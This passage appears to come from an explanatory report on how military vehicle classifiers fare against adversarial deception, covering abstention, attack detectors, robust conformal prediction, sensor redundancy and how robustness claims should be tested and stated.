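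An alarm for unfamiliar inputs should catch targets like the zebra-striped trucks in Ukraine, but even a perfect one would miss some of the best deceptions. A military truck hidden inside the bodywork of a common civilian lorry looks familiar, and so does an exact plywood copy of a military truck.

### Refusing to answer

A classifier can abstain, passing the input to a person instead of answering. If a wrong answer is 50 times as bad as having a person check, the classifier should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong is more than 2%. This rule works only if the classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. The classifier would not abstain on a vehicle it scored as 99% likely to be military, even if an opponent had arranged for half of such vehicles to be civilian.

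In *When Not to Classify*, Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017) argue that detecting an attack is often more important than classifying the input correctly. If someone alters a picture from his own collection and submits it to an online service, nobody else needs to know what the picture shows. A self-driving car that detects an attack could pull over, and a hospital could repeat a scan. The argument fits a drone less well, because its operators want to know what is under the netting. But an alarm would still help them, since a disguised vehicle is worth a closer look.

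Their detector learns which signals inside the network are typical of each class. If an attacker alters a picture of a cat so that the network classifies it as a dog, the signals are likely to be unusual for a dog and typical of a cat. Against one of the strongest attacks of the time, the detector caught 81% of altered CIFAR-10 pictures, with false alarms on 12% of ordinary ones. It could catch 96% if the user accepted false alarms on 28%.

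When altered pictures are rare, most of the pictures the detector rejects are ordinary. If 100 of 10,000 pictures are altered, the detector catches 81 of them but also rejects 1,188 ordinary pictures, so only about 6% of the rejected pictures are attacks.

Miller and colleagues then designed an attack that used full knowledge of both the classifier and the detector. At best, it fooled both in about 25% of attempts. They regard this as only modestly worse than the 19% that got past the detector when the attacker didn't know about it. An opponent who can keep trying may do better, since four independent attempts, each with a 25% chance, have a 68% chance of at least one success. The attack changed one pixel value at a time and kept each change that helped, so a better search might have beaten the detector more often.

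*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to doubt strong claims about detecting attacks. It proves that a detector that handles changes of a given size could be turned into a classifier that resists changes half as large. The proof works for any sensible measure of size, including the number of panels repainted on a truck.

Suppose a program correctly labels every truck in its original paint, and either rejects or correctly labels every truck with up to eight repainted panels. If an enemy repaints four panels and the program rejects the truck, we can try every way of repainting up to four of its panels until the program accepts one. The search must succeed, because one of those ways restores the original truck, which the program accepts. Any version the program accepts differs from the original by at most eight panels,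 so the program's label for it must be correct. The program and the search together therefore correctly classify any truck with up to four repainted panels.

The proof is a good way to check claims, but not a way to build better classifiers, because the search would normally take far too long to be practical. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more resistant than any then known. Researchers later broke many of these detectors completely. The proof also works in the other direction, so allowing a classifier to abstain should at most double the size of the changes it can handle, provided the same kind of search is allowed.

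### Sets of answers

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Suppose developers have 999 labelled vehicles that they didn't use for training, and want the set to contain the true class 95% of the time. For each vehicle, they record the score that the classifier gave to its true class, then take the 50th lowest of these scores as the threshold. For a new vehicle, the program returns every class whose score reaches the threshold. The answer might be "military", "civilian" or "military or civilian".

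The guarantee holds because, if the new vehicle comes from the same source as the other 999, its true-class score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. The set leaves out the true class only if that score is among the 50 lowest, which happens 5% of the time. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) notes that the guarantee holds no matter how bad the classifier is. A bad classifier gives the unhelpful answer "military or civilian" more often.

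The 95% guarantee is an average over all vehicles, so it may not protect against missing rare targets. On the illustrative road, the sets can omit the true class for 500 of the 10,000 vehicles and still meet the guarantee, and those 500 could include all 100 military vehicles. Developers can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each class, if they have enough examples of military vehicles.

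The argument about ranks requires the new vehicle to be enough like the earlier ones that any order of the 1,000 is equally likely. An opponent who alters the new vehicle breaks this condition. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) says that the guarantee then no longer holds and users can't rely on the sets. According to *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, changes too small to see can drastically reduce how often the sets contain the right answer. Hardening the classifier through adversarial training doesn't restore the guarantee, according to earlier work by Gendler and colleagues cited in *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023).

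Gendler and colleagues started a line of research on versions of conformal prediction that tolerate attack. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) gives their definition, which requires the set to still contain the true class with the promised frequency after any change to the input within a fixed limit. To do this, the program must work out what scores the unaltered input might have had.

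Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and a disguised truck scores 0.25 for "military". The ordinary method would leave "military" out of the set. If the developers can prove that no change within the limit moves a score by more than 0.10, the undisguised truck might have scored as much as 0.35, so the robust version keeps "military" in. If the score for "civilian" is also high enough, the answer is "military or civilian", and a person has to check.

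Researchers have several ways to prove how far a score can move. Gendler and colleagues used randomised smoothing, the noise method that also gives guarantees for single answers. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* uses software that checks a network's possible outputs mathematically, so it can cover other kinds of limit. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one noisy copy of each input, which greatly reduces the computation for a small computer on a drone. Its guarantee is weaker in one respect, because coverage holds only on average over the random noise, whereas earlier methods guarantee that any input covered before an attack stays covered. If the noise is fixed in advance, an attacker can break the guarantee.

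Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, suggest that developers attack the labelled examples before using them to set the threshold. The strength of this attack determines how often the prediction sets contain the right answer under a later attack. One strength can work for a range of later attacks, so developers have to guess that range but don't need to know exactly how strong the opponent's attack will be.

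All these methods make the answers less specific. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* reports that Gendler and colleagues' version tends to produce large sets. With a thousand classes, a set of five may still be useful, but with two classes, any set larger than one includes both and doesn't narrow the answer. The limits on how much the opponent can change the input are also usually too small to cover new paint. A user who sees "military or civilian, 95% guaranteed" still learns that the program couldn't rule out either class.

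### A second sensor

The analyst could also compare the camera with another sensor, such as radar. If each misses 5% of trucks and their misses are independent, both miss the same truck only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. Now suppose that a tenth of the time the enemy uses one trick that defeats both, such as parking the truck inside a barn. The joint miss rate becomes

0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 0.25% ≈ 10.2%.

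This is about 41 times as high as the rate for sensors that fail independently. A third sensor that the trick also defeats would lower the miss rate only to 10.0%. Finding a way to detect the trick would help much more. If the trick worked only 1% of the time, two sensors would miss about 1.2% of trucks.

The second sensor still helps, because a single sensor facing the same trick would miss 14.5% of the trucks. But an ordinary test can't show how much it will help. Testers might drive thousands of undisguised trucks past the sensors and confirm that 0.25% of them get past both. This would show that the sensors fail independently when nobody is trying to defeat them, but a planner who used the 0.25% in a war could underestimate the miss rate by a factor of 41.

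The user also has to decide how to combine the answers from two sensors. In the table, each sensor has the usual hit rate of 95% and false-alarm rate of 2%, and the sensors' mistakes are independent.

| Rule for flagging a vehicle | Military flagged | Civilian flagged | Flags that are right | To hide a truck, defeat | To pass off a decoy, fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor flags it | 95 | 198 | 32% | That sensor | That sensor |
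| At least one of two flags it | 99.75 | 392 | 20% | Both | Either |
| Both flag it | 90.25 | 4 | 96% | Either | Both |

No rule for combining two sensors' answers is best against every opponent. If an army mostly hides its trucks, its enemy should follow up a flag from either sensor, but requiring both makes more sense if the army mostly uses decoys. An army that learns which rule its enemy uses can switch to the easier deception, so the enemy should keep the rule secret and look at the two answers separately when there is time.

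Two networks that process the same camera image are a poor substitute for two sensors, because an attack that fools one network often fools the other. Radar and a camera measure different things, so an enemy usually has to do more work to defeat both, although hiding a target inside a barn may be enough.

### What 3,000 tests can show

Suppose testers show the detector 3,000 trucks and it misses none. If its true miss rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^3,000. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 0.1%, so the testers can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 0.1%. This bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

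This is a strong result for trucks like those tested, but counting photographs can overstate it. If the 3,000 photographs show 30 disguises from 100 angles each, the test covers only 30 disguises. If none of them fools the detector, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 10% on the share of disguises that would work. Even that limit assumes that the testers picked their disguises at random from those the enemy might use, but the enemy will search for one that works.

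The opponent's search also means that a failed attack sets no numerical limit on the detector's miss rate against other opponents. If a red team attacks the detector for a month and fails, the miss rate against that team's attacks is low, but a better team might find a disguise that works every time.

A failed attack is still some evidence. Suppose a buyer thinks there is an 80% chance that the detector has a serious weakness, and that the red team would find such a weakness 60% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance of a weakness falls to

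(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 62%.

If the team would find an existing weakness 95% of the time, the chance that one exists despite the team's failure would fall to 17%. These figures are guesses, but they show why the team's skill, time and access matter as much as its failure. A successful attack is much easier to interpret because it proves that a weakness exists.

### What a claim should state

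A useful claim about a classifier names the opponent that the developers had in mind, the changes he could make, the date and the evidence. For the road detector, an invented but usable claim might read as follows:

In tests completed on 1 September, the detector flagged 95% of undisguised military trucks and 2% of civilian vehicles. Five testers with a captured drone then had six weeks to defeat the detector. They could use paint, nets and branches but could not change a truck's outline. Their best disguise cut the detection rate for military trucks to 20%.

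This gives an analyst the likelihood ratios of 0.05 and 0.82 to calculate with, and she can judge for herself how likely the enemy is to have found the same disguise. If she learns that the enemy has started fitting false cargo boxes, she knows that the tests didn't cover them. She can tell from the date whether the enemy has had time to adapt since the test, and whether the developers have replaced the detector.

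Official guidance supplies parts of such a claim. The developers could use the 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, to describe their testers' access with a standard term such as "gray-box", but a buyer couldn't use it to determine which attacks a particular drone should withstand. A test that covered the camouflage, concealment and deception in the 2023 National Academies report would have to include far larger changes than the changes of a few grey levels used in most laboratory benchmarks.

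The Pentagon testing office's statement about missile defence and "simple countermeasures" is closer to a full claim, because it includes the size of the attack and the kind of deception. But a reader can't tell whether a warhead inside a balloon counts as a simple countermeasure.

DARPA's SABER programme could provide field evidence, which is the scarcest kind, but its detailed results may stay secret because a list of successful attacks would also help an enemy. Commanders who use the tested systems would still need to know how long the attacking team tried, what access it had and how far the hit rate fell.
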